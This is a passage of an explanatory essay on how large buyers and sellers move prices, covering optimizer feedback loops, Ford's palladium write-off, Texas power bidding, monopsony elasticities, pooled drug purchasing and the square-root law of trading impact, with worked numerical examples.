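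The number of rounds can also be a problem, because a design optimizer learns how the market responds only when the firm buys something, whereas a software company can replace a model several times a month. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a procedure that finds a stable mixture in about d × log(1/error) deployments, where d is the number of settings, and shows that no procedure can do much better in the worst case when the error is small. Ignoring constants, ten settings and an error of 0.01 take about 46 deployments, compared with 10,000 for the general no-regret method. A firm that buys once a quarter would need eleven and a half years to make 46 deployments. The paper also shows that when ρ is at or below the threshold of 1, averaging the models in a suitable stable mixture produces a single stable model. Similarly,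 in the market example at c = 1, the orders alternate between 80 and 0, and their average, 40, is the stable order.

None of these procedures needs a description of how prices respond, and all of them end at the price-taking outcome. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, reaching the optimum usually requires exploring the whole response, even when it is smooth, and step-by-step methods are sure to succeed only if the loss is convex after allowing for the change in the data. The straight-line market meets that condition, so the buyer could try orders of 50, 45, 40 and 35 and keep the one that actually gained the most. If it already knew the response well enough to simulate it, it could run the same search without buying anything. Either way, it needs to know what happens to the price at other quantities, but it doesn't need to know why.

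### Ford's palladium

In the example, one program both chooses the design and sets the order. In a large company, different departments may do these jobs, and the loop can break between them. Ford Motor Company lost about $1 billion, apparently in this way.

Catalytic converters use platinum-group metals to clean a car's exhaust. In the early 1990s car makers largely switched from platinum to palladium, which then cost about $120 an ounce and was better at removing hydrocarbons (WardsAuto, 2000). *Not So Precious Anymore* (Corbett, 2001) reports that by 2001 the car industry was using about 160 of the 250 tons of palladium produced each year, and that Russia mined around 70 percent of the total. The price passed $1,000 an ounce in January 2001.

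The fullest account of Ford's purchases is by the federal judge who heard a shareholder suit over them, Haight (2005), in *Fadem v. Ford Motor Co*. Between 31 July 2000 and 9 February 2001, Ford signed a series of forward contracts, which fix today the price of metal for later delivery. It paid up to $1,050 an ounce. The shareholders alleged that purchasing staff had recommended the stockpile in the first half of 2000, and that Ford bought enough to last through the end of 2002 at its current rate of use. Then the price fell by more than half, and Ford finished developing a catalyst that needed far less palladium. Ford wrote off $953 million. (The Northern Miner's *Ford takes writedown on PGM stockpile* repeated a report that Ford had paid as much as $1,500 an ounce, but it also put the record market price at about $1,100, so the court's figure is more believable.)

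Ford didn't disclose the size of its palladium stockpile. A London analyst estimated it at 1.8 million ounces, according to Just Auto's summary of a Financial Times report. USGS (2002) instead divided Ford's $1 billion write-off by the fall in the palladium price during 2001, from $940 to $435 an ounce, which gives almost 2 million ounces. Both estimates are rough, but each is more than a quarter of world demand in 2001, which was 6.73 million ounces according to figures from the refiner Johnson Matthey in Just Auto.

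The Financial Times also reported that Ford's purchasing department did not know its engineers were close to a breakthrough. The order dismissing another shareholder suit, *Salsitz v. Nasser* (U.S. District Court, E.D. Michigan, 2002), describes a more detailed version of this claim, in which the plaintiff alleged that Ford left palladium purchases to the people who bought its steel and copper, and that they did not stay in touch with the treasury or the engineers. Neither suit got far enough to test the claim. In the New York case, former employees described standing teams in which buyers and research engineers discussed new technology. Haight found no evidence of what the two groups had told each other, and concluded that the shareholders had at best arguably shown negligence, not fraud.

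In August 2000, a week after the first contract, a senior executive said in a speech that Ford would cut costs by switching nine vehicle lines from palladium to platinum within a year. The shareholders objected that Ford couldn't save money by using less of a metal it had agreed to buy at a fixed price. They had a point, though the speech came early in the buying and Haight found no sign that the executive knew how much more Ford would buy. Once a firm has committed to buy a metal, using less of it saves only the resale value of the surplus. A design optimizer that values each ounce saved at the market price of $1,000 will overstate the benefit by $565 an ounce if the surplus later sells for $435.

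### What Ford's buying can explain

Ford's contracts can't explain most of the price rise. Palladium had already reached $825 in early 2000 and was at about $680 in mid-March, months before Ford signed the first one. Hilliard, in *Platinum-Group Metals*, the US Geological Survey's yearbook chapter for 2000, blamed unreliable Russian supply for the third year running.

The last part of the rise, from $680 to about $1,100, is harder to divide between Russia and Ford. Russia halted shipments without warning in early December 2000 for the rest of the year. If Russian shipments are normally even, one missing month is about 6 percent of a year's mine output. Ford's stockpile was about 20 percent of world demand in 2000 (about 9 million ounces, inferred from the 25 percent fall in demand in 2001). Suppose the elasticities of supply and of the other buyers' demand add up to between 0.5 and 1. Extra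 demand of 20 percent then raises the price by 20 to 40 percent, which is between a third and two thirds of the rise. This probably overstates Ford's share, since it treats the whole stockpile as extra demand in a single year. The two causes were also not independent. According to the Financial Times, the Russian cuts pushed Ford and other car makers into fixed-price contracts, and nobody buying in December could know how long the halt would last.

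The fall had several causes too. The price had dropped to around $660 by early May 2001, three months after Ford's last contract. You would expect this if Ford's buying had been holding the price up, but General Motors was also planning to cut its use by 40 to 60 percent over three to four years, with perhaps half of that cut coming in 2001. Hilliard's chapter for 2001 attributed the lower price to weaker demand from car makers. Johnson Matthey's figures show that demand from electronics companies also fell by more than two thirds, which had nothing to do with Ford.

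Falling car sales explain very little of Ford's surplus, so the new catalyst must account for much more of it. Ford reported selling 433,000 fewer vehicles worldwide in 2001 than in 2000. At the 4 to 5 grams of palladium per converter that the Financial Times assumed, those vehicles would have used at most 70,000 ounces, or 4 percent of the stockpile, with one converter each, and 8 percent with two.

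Ford's size then made the surplus hard to sell. Corbett (2002) reported in *Material Matters* that after the write-down, platinum-group metal prices fell again on the New York exchange and traders expected Ford to sell its stock. A Johnson Matthey manager thought Ford would avoid selling quickly because the market was already weak. Recycling Today's *Ford Selling Precious Metals Stockpile* quotes Ford's annual report, which confirmed that the company was reducing the excess. Valuing 1.8 million ounces at $435 each again ignores Ford's effect on the price, this time as a seller. If the elasticities add up to 0.5, selling all of it within a year would have cut the price roughly in half.

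Ford's remedy was to have its Treasurer's Office carry out or coordinate any price hedging that came with buying materials. This could have limited the loss from a falling price, but the buyers still wouldn't have known that the engineers were about to need less metal.

### How an operator can notice the failure

An operator who logs the price read, the quantity ordered and the price paid can often detect the loop. In the table for c = 0.5, the order rises by 80 units in the first round and the price comes out 40 above the forecast. In the second round the order falls by 40 and the price comes out 20 below. The forecast error is always half the change in the order, so the operator can calculate c from the log. Outside events such as the Russian halt also cause forecast errors, but there is no particular reason for those errors to be proportional to changes in one firm's orders. A boom that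 raises the firm's orders and everyone else's together can produce the same pattern, as in the memory market of 2026, so a match is good reason to suspect the loop but does not reliably measure the firm's effect on the price.

The error disappears once the orders settle, even though the buyer is still buying too much. Fixed-price contracts also hide the problem. Ford paid the prices it had agreed to, and as the market rose, its earlier purchases looked like bargains. One former employee said purchasing staff had a paper profit on them. A large buyer can create such a profit just by buying more. If it buys 20 units at 30 and its next 20 push the price to 40, the first batch shows a gain of 200, which may vanish when the buying stops. An operator should therefore be wary of gains on a stockpile the firm is still building.

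An optimizer that ignores its effect on prices may also keep flipping between materials. Suppose a part works equally well in either of two metals. Metal B costs $1,100 a kilogram however much the firm buys. Metal A costs $1,000 if the firm buys none and $1,200 if the firm uses it for every part. When A is at $1,000, the optimizer switches to it, which raises the price to $1,200, so the optimizer switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Farina and Perdomo describe a simple learning problem in which retraining produces the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. The flipping firm pays $1,150 on average, which is worse than staying with B. Choosing at random doesn't help if the price follows each order, because the firm still pays $1,200 whenever it picks A. If the price of A rises evenly with the share of parts that use it, the firm can stop the flipping by making half its parts from each metal,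 since both then cost $1,100 and the optimizer has no reason to switch. The cheapest split is to make a quarter of the parts from A, at an average of $1,087.50 a kilogram.

Switching isn't always a mistake. Car makers that moved from platinum to palladium and back were partly responding to price changes caused by Russia. The sign that a firm is reacting to its own effect on prices is that a material becomes expensive soon after the firm adopts it and cheap soon after the firm drops it. Where a new design takes years to certify, a single switch can take a decade, and the people who see it finish may not remember how it began.

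The third sign is a forecast that works in testing but fails in use. Past prices don't include the effect of orders the optimizer hadn't yet placed, so a test on historical data can't reveal the problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes data shifts with outside causes from those caused by a model's own deployment, and notes that feedback effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. It describes some forecasts as self-negating, because people act on them in ways that prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a forecast that a metal will stay cheap is self-negating if it leads a large buyer to order enough to raise the price.

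An operator can tell the two kinds of shift apart by running the optimizer for a while without buying what it recommends. In the market example, the price would stay at 20 and the forecast would look perfect until the first real order raised the price to 60. If the optimizer is already in use, the operator can compare its forecasts for materials the firm buys in bulk with those for materials it hardly buys. General inflation would make both sets of forecasts less accurate, while the firm's own orders would mostly affect those for the bulk materials.

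## Describing the market's response with a single curve

A large buyer can avoid both the swings and the overbuying if it knows what price it would pay at each quantity. Suppose it buys q units at a price P(q), and let P′(q) be the slope, the amount by which one more unit raises the price. The extra unit costs P(q). It also adds P′(q) to the cost of each of the q units the buyer was already taking. The buyer should stop at the quantity where these two costs together equal what the last unit is worth:

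marginal value = P(q) + q × P′(q).

In the straight-line market with c = 0.5, the best order was 40 units at a price of 40. At that point, an extra unit adds 40 + 40 × 0.5 = 60 to the total cost, which equals its value (100 − 40).

Subtracting the price from both sides and dividing by it gives the rule in the form economists usually use:

(marginal value − price) / price = q × P′(q) / P(q) = 1 / (elasticity of residual supply).

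This elasticity is the percentage by which the buyer's purchases would rise if it paid one percent more. At 40 units, raising the price from 40 to 40.4 would bring in another 0.8 units, or 2 percent. The elasticity is therefore 2, and the last unit should be worth 50 percent more than its price. This matches the example, where the last unit is worth 60 and the price is 40.

One over this elasticity equals m, the percentage by which a one percent larger order raises the price. For the firm that buys 30 tonnes of the invented metal at $1,000 a kilogram, m is 0.6, so the last tonne should be worth $1,600 a kilogram to it. The operator can apply the rule by replacing $1,000 with $1,600 in the design program's price list, but only if the program compares alloys that all need about 30 tonnes.

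### Who gains and who loses

If the line 20 + 0.5q also gives the suppliers' cost of producing each unit, the rule's effect on them is easy to calculate.

| | Price taker | Buyer using the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units bought | 53.3 | 40 | −13.3 |
| Price | 46.7 | 40 | −6.7 |
| Buyer's gain | 1,422 | 1,600 | +178 |
| Suppliers' gain | 711 | 400 | −311 |
| Total | 2,133 | 2,000 | −133 |

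Most of the suppliers' loss, 267, goes to the buyer, who pays 6.7 less for each of the 40 units still traded. The combined gain of the buyer and suppliers falls because 13.3 units are no longer traded, though each was worth more to the buyer than it cost to make. Losing those units costs the buyer 89 and the suppliers 44. A firm that evaluates its purchasing software by its savings will therefore count its own net gain of 178 but not the suppliers' total loss of 311.

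When there are other buyers, the large firm's residual supply curve shows only the net effect of a price change on everyone else. Suppose the large firm in the invented market cuts its order from 40 tonnes to 30 and the price drops from $1,200 to $1,000. The mines and recyclers lose $20.5 million, while the other buyers gain $13.5 million by paying less for their metal. The curve shows only the $7 million difference. Working out how much each group gains or loses requires separate curves for the sellers and the other buyers.

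### Why the curve is enough for a single decision

The buyer's gain from q units is the value of those units minus P(q) × q. The market affects this gain only through P. If two markets have the same residual supply curve, the best order is the same in both, even if one has three mines that watch each other closely and the other has three hundred that don't. So for a single decision, an optimizer that has the right curve gains nothing from also knowing what produced it.

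Labour economists now define an employer's power over wages this way. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure it by the elasticity η, the percentage of its workforce a firm would lose if it alone cut wages by one percent. η can be small because there are few other employers, because workers care about things other than pay, or because they don't hear about other jobs. Whatever the reason, the employer's most profitable wage is η/(1 + η) times what the last worker adds to revenue. With η = 2, the wage is two thirds of what the last worker adds, the same ratio as 40 to 60 in the straight-line market.

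The result holds only if all units trade at one price, the curve already includes everyone else's response, and today's order does not change the curve the buyer will face tomorrow.

The buyer doesn't always need to know how high the curve is. In many electricity auctions, for example, traders submit a schedule of quantities at different prices instead of a single order. Suppose the price is a + 0.5q and the buyer doesn't know a. It can submit the schedule q = (100 − p)/1.5, which gets it 40 units at a price of 40 if a is 20, and 30 units at a price of 55 if a is 40. These are the same orders it would have chosen had it known a. The schedule works because outside events move the curve up or down without changing its slope, so the buyer only needs to know the slope. If events also change the slope, no single schedule is best in every case.

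A large seller can use the same reasoning with the signs reversed:

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / (elasticity of residual demand).

The toolmaker that sells 1,000 grinders a week at $90 has to cut its price by about 2 cents to sell one more. It loses those 2 cents on each of the other 1,000, or $20 in total, so the extra grinder adds about $70 to revenue. The toolmaker should expand only if it can make another grinder for less than that.

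### How well Texas power companies used their curves

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, tested the seller's rule on Texas power companies. Researchers can rarely do this because they don't know firms' costs, so they usually assume that firms maximise profit and infer the costs from that. But Hortaçsu and Puller had hourly records of which power plants were running and could calculate what each one spent on fuel, maintenance and pollution permits.

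Texas generators sold most of their power under private contracts. About 2 to 5 percent went through a balancing market, which the grid operator, ERCOT, ran to cover last-minute changes in supply and demand. Each company submitted an hourly schedule of up to 40 points stating how much it would raise or cut its output at each price. ERCOT then found the price at which the schedules matched demand, and everyone traded at that price. Almost no consumers could respond to prices at such short notice, so a company's residual demand curve was total demand minus the other companies' bids.

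Private contracts change the rule slightly. A company that has already sold 500 megawatts at a fixed price gains nothing on them when the market price rises. Its markup should therefore depend only on what it sells beyond its contracts:

price − marginal cost = (output − contracted output) / (sales lost per $1 rise in price).

If a company has contracted to deliver more than it produces, it has to buy the difference, and it should bid below its cost to push the price down. (The same correction applies to large buyers. If the buyer in the straight-line market had fixed the price of 30 of its units in advance, it should order 47.5 units instead of 40, since a higher price would cost it nothing extra on those 30.)

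The contracts were secret, but Hortaçsu and Puller found a way to infer them. Under the rule, a company bids exactly its marginal cost at the quantity it has contracted to deliver, so the contracted quantity is where its bid curve crosses its marginal cost curve. This works even if the company gets the size of its markup wrong, as long as it marks prices up when selling and down when buying, which every firm they interviewed knew to do.

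They studied weekdays from 6:00 to 6:15 p.m. between September 2001 and January 2003, leaving out hours when congested power lines split the state into separate markets. For each company, they calculated the most profitable schedule and scored its actual bids on a scale where 100 percent is the profit from that schedule and zero is the profit from staying out of the balancing market.

| Company | Share of possible profit | Actual, $ per hour | Possible, $ per hour |
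|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 79% | 3,422 | 4,333 |
| Brownsville (a small city utility) | 50% | 173 | 343 |
| TXU | 39% | 1,243 | 3,159 |
| Calpine | 37% | 820 | 2,214 |
| Central Power and Light | 8% | 185 | 2,407 |
| Guadalupe | 6% | 140 | 2,380 |

Reliant, the second-largest generator, had the highest score, though it drops to 70 percent if calculated with the actual stepped curve of rival bids instead of a smoothed one. Two industrial companies did worse than they would have by staying out. Companies with more to sell generally scored higher, but size alone accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in scores. TXU was larger than Reliant but scored only half as high.

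Nearly all the low scorers made the mistake of asking for so much money to change their output that ERCOT seldom called on them. In Hortaçsu and Puller's example from one evening, Guadalupe could have adjusted a plant's output in either direction at a cost of $28 a megawatt-hour, but it offered to produce more only above $33 and to cut back only below $11.

Hortaçsu and Puller think the most likely reason is the cost of a trading operation. One trader estimated that even a simple one would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The running cost alone is about $114 an hour, which could explain why the smallest utilities didn't bother. This explanation is less convincing for Guadalupe, which missed out on more than $2,200 an hour, although that figure is for early evening, a peak time, and other hours may have offered less.

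### Two ways to get the curve

A Texas trader could use level 4 knowledge to work out the residual demand curve from its rivals' circumstances. Public records showed how efficiently each plant burned fuel, and some companies bought live readings of rivals' output from Genscape, a firm that had put sensors near the transmission lines. Rivals' contracts were not visible, so the trader would have had to estimate how much each rival had probably sold in advance and then calculate how a profit-seeking company in that position would bid.

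The other way to get the curve needs only subtraction. ERCOT published the total of all bids two days later, so a trader could subtract its own bids and see what its rivals had jointly offered at each price. If the rivals were likely to do much the same this evening, the trader had its curve, which is level 2.

Hortaçsu and Puller tested the second method. For each company, they took the rivals' combined bids from three days earlier, assumed the rivals would repeat them, and calculated the best response. This response would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 if the company had seen its rivals' actual bids for that evening. Even a perfect model of the rivals could therefore have added only about 1 percent. Most companies were losing more than half of the possible profit because they didn't do this simple calculation.

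That is strong evidence for the single curve, but the calculation changes one company's bids and holds everyone else's fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if all the companies adopted the method and began reacting to one another. Later research on the same market looked at how strategically each company reasoned about its rivals. The method also relied on ERCOT publishing the bids, whereas nobody publishes how much rhenium every mine would sell at every price.

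In the Texas data, producing the balancing power cost $6,303 an hour more than it would have if every company had bid its true costs. The large companies' use of their curves accounted for only part of this waste. If just the six most strategic companies had bid their true costs, the bill would have fallen by $1,203 an hour. The other 81 percent of the waste came from companies that bid so cautiously that their cheap plants stood idle. These figures come from only 62 evenings, mostly in the market's first six months, when inexperience was probably at its worst.

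### Estimating a curve from prices and quantities

Where nobody publishes bids, a firm has to estimate its curve from its own records. Plotting the price against the quantity it bought each year and drawing a line through the points can give a badly wrong estimate, because the firm's orders usually change for reasons that also move the price.

In the invented metal market, the true slope is $20 a kilogram for each extra tonne. Suppose that in a boom the other buyers want 17 tonnes more than before at every price, and the large firm raises its own order from 30 tonnes to 33. The price rises from $1,000 to $1,400. A line through the two years has a slope of $133 a kilogram for each extra tonne, nearly seven times too steep, because most of the price rise came from the other buyers' extra demand and not from the firm's three tonnes. Suppose instead that there is no boom, but recyclers find a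 new source of scrap and offer 15 tonnes more at every price. The firm responds by buying 35 tonnes, and the price falls to $800. The line now slopes down by $40 a kilogram for each extra tonne, and an optimizer that relied on it would calculate that buying more makes the metal cheaper.

To find the true slope, the firm needs changes in its own orders that are unrelated to the rest of the market. For example, if a fire at its casting plant cuts its order by 6 tonnes and the price ends up $120 lower than it otherwise would have been, the slope is 120/6, or $20. Economists call such an event an instrument. It is valid only if it affects the price solely through the firm's order, so a fire that also shuts a neighbouring recycler does not qualify. The firm can also create the variation itself by randomly raising or lowering its planned orders by a tonne or two. The price will still move for other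 reasons, but those movements average out over enough orders.

Even a good instrument can give a misleading estimate if the firm changes something besides the amount it buys. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies of employers. The average elasticity was about 2 in studies that used sudden changes in wages and in randomised experiments, but 4.1 in studies that used sudden changes in demand for the employer's product. One likely reason is that a firm facing higher demand also recruits harder and improves conditions, so it attracts more workers than the higher wage alone would. A manufacturer short of metal might similarly accept lower purity or pay its suppliers sooner, which would make the supply curve it faces look flatter than it is.

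An estimate of the slope that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction is still much better than the slope of zero implied by a price list. If the buyer in the straight-line market believes the slope is 0.25 instead of 0.5 and applies the rule at the price it actually pays, it buys 45.7 units and gets 82 percent of the possible improvement over a price taker. If it believes the slope is 1, it buys 32 units and gets 64 percent. But if its estimate is seven times too steep, it buys 16 units and gains 1,024, well below the price taker's 1,422.

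### A labour market where small buyers move the price

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where anyone can post small online tasks and workers choose which to do. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found that a single employer, or requester, can have considerable power in this market, even though its openness suggests otherwise.

Dube and colleagues used experiments in which researchers set the pay at random, which rules out the confusion that a boom causes in the metal market. Caldwell and colleagues describe one in which workers who had finished a screening task were offered between 5 and 15 cents per image to classify more. Workers were only slightly more likely to accept the higher offers. The elasticity was about 0.1, so tripling the pay would attract only about 12 percent more workers. Dube and colleagues also analysed a large set of tasks from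 the website, using machine learning to allow for differences between the tasks, and again got about 0.1.

Under this rule, when the elasticity is 0.1, the most profitable pay is one eleventh of what the work is worth to the requester. A requester who values a task at $1.10 should offer 10 cents.

This result shows that the check based on market share can fail. A requester with a thousandth of the work on the site has an s of 0.001, which makes m tiny for any reasonable elasticities, yet the experiments imply an m of 10. The formula for m assumes that everyone trades at one public price, roughly as on a metals exchange. On Mechanical Turk, each requester sets its own rate, and a worker who turns down one task may not easily find an equivalent one. An operator whose optimizer buys from many small contractors should measure the response to its own offers, however small its share.

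The figure is extreme even for labour markets. A recruitment experiment by the Mexican government gave an elasticity of 2.15, and Caldwell and colleagues consider it perhaps the cleanest experiment of its kind. The median of their 73 studies is 1.9. At that median, an employer would pay about two thirds of the value a worker adds, if nothing else limited the wage.

### When a larger order lowers the price

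Many purchasing managers would find this odd, since in their experience large customers get discounts. A supplier with high setup costs can charge less per unit for a long production run. Suppliers also get better at making a product as they make more of it, and a big customer can threaten to buy elsewhere.

The rule still holds when the curve slopes down, but the buyer should order more than a price taker would. Suppose the price is 60 − 0.2q and the marginal value is still 100 − q. A price taker settles at 50 units and a price of 50. But one more unit would lower the price by 0.2 on all 50, so its full cost is only 40. The best order is 66.7 units, where the last unit is worth 33.3 and has a price of 46.7. The buyer pays more for that unit than it is worth because buying it makes the others cheaper, and the total gain rises from 1,250 to 1,333. A design optimizer with a fixed price list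 leaves out this effect, so it will undervalue a design that uses the same bearing in five products.

Discounts often come in steps, which a slope can't describe. If parts cost $10 each for orders under 1,000 and $9 each for orders of 1,000 or more, then 950 parts cost $9,500 and 1,000 parts cost $9,000. An optimizer has to compare the total costs on both sides of the step directly.

A supplier's learning is harder to represent with a single curve. If an order this year makes the supplier more efficient next year, part of the benefit is a lower price on later orders, which a curve for one year leaves out.

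Bargaining is the least predictable of the three. *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Wang and Zahur, 2024) summarises a theory in which buyers who merge get a lower price if the seller's costs rise more and more steeply with output, and a higher price otherwise. An invented example shows why. Two hospitals each want 10 doses of a drug that is worth $30 a dose to them. Each agrees on a price halfway between $30 and the seller's cost per dose of supplying that hospital.

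Suppose first that 10 doses cost the seller $50 in total and 20 doses cost $200. If the hospitals bargain separately, each one's order raises the seller's cost from $50 to $200, or $15 a dose, and the price is $22.50 a dose. If they bargain together, their 20 doses cost the seller an average of $10 each and the price is $20, so merging saves them $2.50 a dose.

Suppose instead that the seller pays $100 to set up and $5 for each dose. A hospital bargaining alone can argue that the other hospital's order will cover the setup anyway, so serving it costs $5 a dose and the price is $17.50. If the two hospitals bargain together, there is no other order to cover the setup. Their 20 doses cost $200, or $10 each, and the price rises to $20.

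Before they merge, the hospitals can't tell from the prices they have paid which of these will happen. They need to know something about the seller's costs.

### What happened when health systems pooled their orders

Wang and Zahur studied purchases of drugs for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and bacterial infections in 106 countries from 2007 to 2017. Countries bought directly from manufacturers or pooled their orders, either nationally through central medical stores or internationally through the United Nations or the Global Fund, which finances programmes against the first three diseases. To separate the effect of pooling from differences between countries and drugs, they compared the prices the same country paid for the same drug through different channels.

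International pooling cut prices by 13 to 20 percent compared with direct purchases, according to UMass Amherst's *Pooled Buying Can Reduce Costs of Life-Saving Drugs, But Planning is Key*, which summarises the published version of the study. National pooling didn't consistently reduce prices. Small buyers gained the most from joining an international pool, as you would expect if larger orders get lower prices.

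Volume may not explain the whole saving, though. The price a country pays through the Global Fund depends partly on whether the pooled order reaches an agreed threshold and partly on how early the country orders. Countries that used the fund had to order about 114 days further ahead than those buying directly. Manufacturers may be giving some of the discount in return for more notice. If so, an optimizer that attributed all of it to volume would overestimate the discount on a large last-minute order.

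The number of suppliers also affects how much pooling lowers prices, but the direction of the effect seems to depend on the kind of pool. Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2020), in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*, studied forty important drug molecules in seven countries and found that centralised public purchasing lowered prices, though by less where there were few suppliers. Wang and Zahur found the same pattern for pooling within a country and the reverse for pooling between countries. It would therefore be risky to assume that one kind of pool would get the same discount as another.

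China's national programme is more explicit about what manufacturers receive in return. *The impact of the centralized volume-based procurement policy* describes how public hospitals submit purchase volumes equal to 60 to 70 percent of the previous year's estimated use, and companies offer lower prices in exchange for the larger orders. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of procurement mechanisms on medicines price with a global perspective*, reviewed 49 studies of drug purchasing, 40 of them about this programme. Prices of the selected drugs fell significantly, but some other drugs, especially substitutes, became more expensive. A hospital that still needs the substitutes will save less than it would expect from the curve for the selected drug. He, Xiong and colleagues also concluded that pooling doesn't lower prices if the volume is too small.

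After Brazil's health ministry began buying the lymphoma drug rituximab centrally, it obtained discounts of nearly 70 percent from the reference price, according to *Financial impact of centralized purchasing of rituximab*. New manufacturers then entered the market, and after 2020 other public buyers paid prices close to the ministry's. A curve of price against purchase volume fitted to the early years would have greatly exaggerated what a small buyer could save by joining a large one in 2021.

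### Building the curve into an optimizer

The curve applies to a battery both when it buys electricity and when it sells it. Charging raises the price it pays, and discharging lowers the price it receives. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage*, build this effect into a program that designs a battery's bids.

A neural network reads the past day's prices and electricity demand and forecasts prices for the next 24 hours. An optimization step then calculates what stored energy will be worth later and turns this into bids to charge or discharge. Finally, a simulated market decides which bids succeed. In the version for a price taker, the simulation uses historical prices. In the version for a price maker, the price becomes

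price = λ − f(discharge − charge),

where λ is the price without the battery and f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. This is a response model in its simplest form, since f contains nothing about power plants or the people who run them.

During training, the program compares the battery's simulated charging and discharging with what would have been best in hindsight, then adjusts the neural network to bring the two closer. The network therefore learns to make forecasts that lead to good bids, even if other forecasts would be more accurate on average. Because a small change in a bid usually has no effect on the outcome but occasionally causes a large jump, the program has no reliable way to calculate which direction to adjust. Yi and colleagues add a little random noise to the bids to smooth out the jumps.

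The program was trained on New York City prices from 2017 and 2018 and tested on prices from 2019, with a battery that can deliver half a megawatt. The tests used a linear f, in which discharging at full power lowers the price by $5 a megawatt-hour, and a cubic f, in which it lowers the price by $12.50. With both, the program earned more than a conventional program that handled forecasting, bidding and the market separately.

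Such a small battery would hardly affect New York's prices, so these values of f are best seen as representing a much larger battery. The tests also calculated profits with the same f used in training, so they don't show how much an error in f would reduce profits. Yi and colleagues leave estimating f to future work, whereas the algorithm in *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer* (2025) learns how its bids affect its revenue as it trades.

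A battery owner that knows its curve will sometimes hold back power to keep the price up. Qi and Xu (2025), in *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence*, show that storage owners in California asked for much higher prices in January 2024 than would have been best in hindsight. They may have been using market power, but an owner who expects an evening price spike would bid the same way, and the grid operator can't easily distinguish the two. Qi and Xu propose a cap on bids that rises when future demand is more uncertain. In their simulations, the cap cut the cost of running the power system by 0.17 percent. It also raised the storage owners' profits by about 10 percent, because they, like Guadalupe in Texas, had been asking for more than was profitable.

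## Measuring price impact and spreading purchases over time

A single curve describes a purchase made all at once, but many large buyers can choose how quickly to buy, and the price they pay today may depend on what they bought yesterday. Stock trading is the best market for studying this because exchanges record every trade and a large fund may place thousands of big orders a year, whereas an engine maker might sign one contract for rhenium.

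A fund that wants to buy a million shares usually splits the purchase into many small trades, called child orders, and spreads them over hours or days. Traders call the whole purchase a metaorder.

Each child order can affect the price in three ways. Temporary impact changes only the price of the trade that causes it. If the fund pays $50.05 for shares quoted at $50.00, and the next buyer can get them for $50.00 again, the five cents were temporary. Permanent impact changes the price for everyone from then on. Decaying impact, also called transient impact, raises the price for later buyers too, but fades over hours or days. Peak impact is the total change in price between the start and the end of a metaorder.

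### Kyle's reason for a linear response

The economist Albert Kyle gave the classic explanation of price impact in 1985. In his model, one trader knows what a share is worth, other people trade for unrelated reasons, and dealers called market makers set the price. The market makers see only the net total of all orders, and they raise the price when that total is positive because the informed trader may be buying.

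Suppose the share trades at $100 and the market makers think its true value is normally distributed around that price, with a standard deviation of $2. The random orders add up to a net total with a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. In equilibrium, the price rises by

$2 / (2 × 10,000) = $0.0001 for each share in the total.

An informed trader who knows the share is worth $102 expects to gain x × (2 − 0.0001x) dollars from buying x shares. The best order is 10,000 shares, which raises the price by $1, half of the $2 gap between price and value. The market makers' rule, which raises the price by $1 when orders total 10,000 shares, is also correct given how this trader behaves. Informed and random orders vary equally, so the market makers expect half of that total to be informed. The trader orders 5,000 shares when the share is worth $1 more than its price before the order.

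A pension fund that buys 10,000 shares and knows nothing about the company also raises the price by $1, because the market makers can't tell it apart from the informed trader. In this model, impact is proportional to order size, and it is permanent because the market makers have changed their estimate of the share's value.

### The square-root law

Measurements of real metaorders don't fit a straight line. On average, the impact grows with the square root of the order:

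peak impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V).

Here Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the number the whole market trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and Y is a constant not far from 1.

Suppose a fund buys a million shares at about $50 each, or $50 million in total. Ten million shares trade each day, and the daily volatility is 2 percent. The order is 10 percent of daily volume, so if Y is 1, the peak impact is 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63 percent. The fund pays less than that on average, because its first child orders trade before the price has moved far. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, describe how impact also grows with the square root of the shares bought so far, so the first quarter of the shares causes half of the impact. The average of such a curve is two thirds of its peak,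 so the fund's average cost is about 0.42 percent, or $210,000. Maitrier and colleagues put Y between 0.5 and 1, and the cost would be $105,000 if Y were 0.5.

A straight line that is right for large orders badly underestimates the impact of small ones:

| Order as a share of daily volume | Peak impact, square-root law | Peak impact, straight line fitted at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.063% | 0.006% |
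| 1% | 0.20% | 0.063% |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.63% |

Spreading the order also changes the rule for how much to buy. In the invented metal market, every tonne traded at one price, so an extra tonne made all the others more expensive. The fund has already paid for its earlier shares by the time the last child order raises the price, so the last share costs only its own price. If the fund values the shares at 0.63 percent above the starting price, it should stop at about 10 percent of daily volume. (This ignores any effect on the fund's next metaorder.)

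The speed of a purchase has surprisingly little effect on its price impact. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two metaorders of the same size, one making up 0.1 percent of trading while it lasts and the other 1 percent. The second finishes in a tenth of the time, yet both move the price by about the same amount. The paper's evidence covers orders up to roughly a tenth of daily volume, so the $50 million example is at the edge of the range. The square-root law also seems to fail for very small orders, whose impact is closer to linear.

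### Testing the law in Tokyo and on Apple shares

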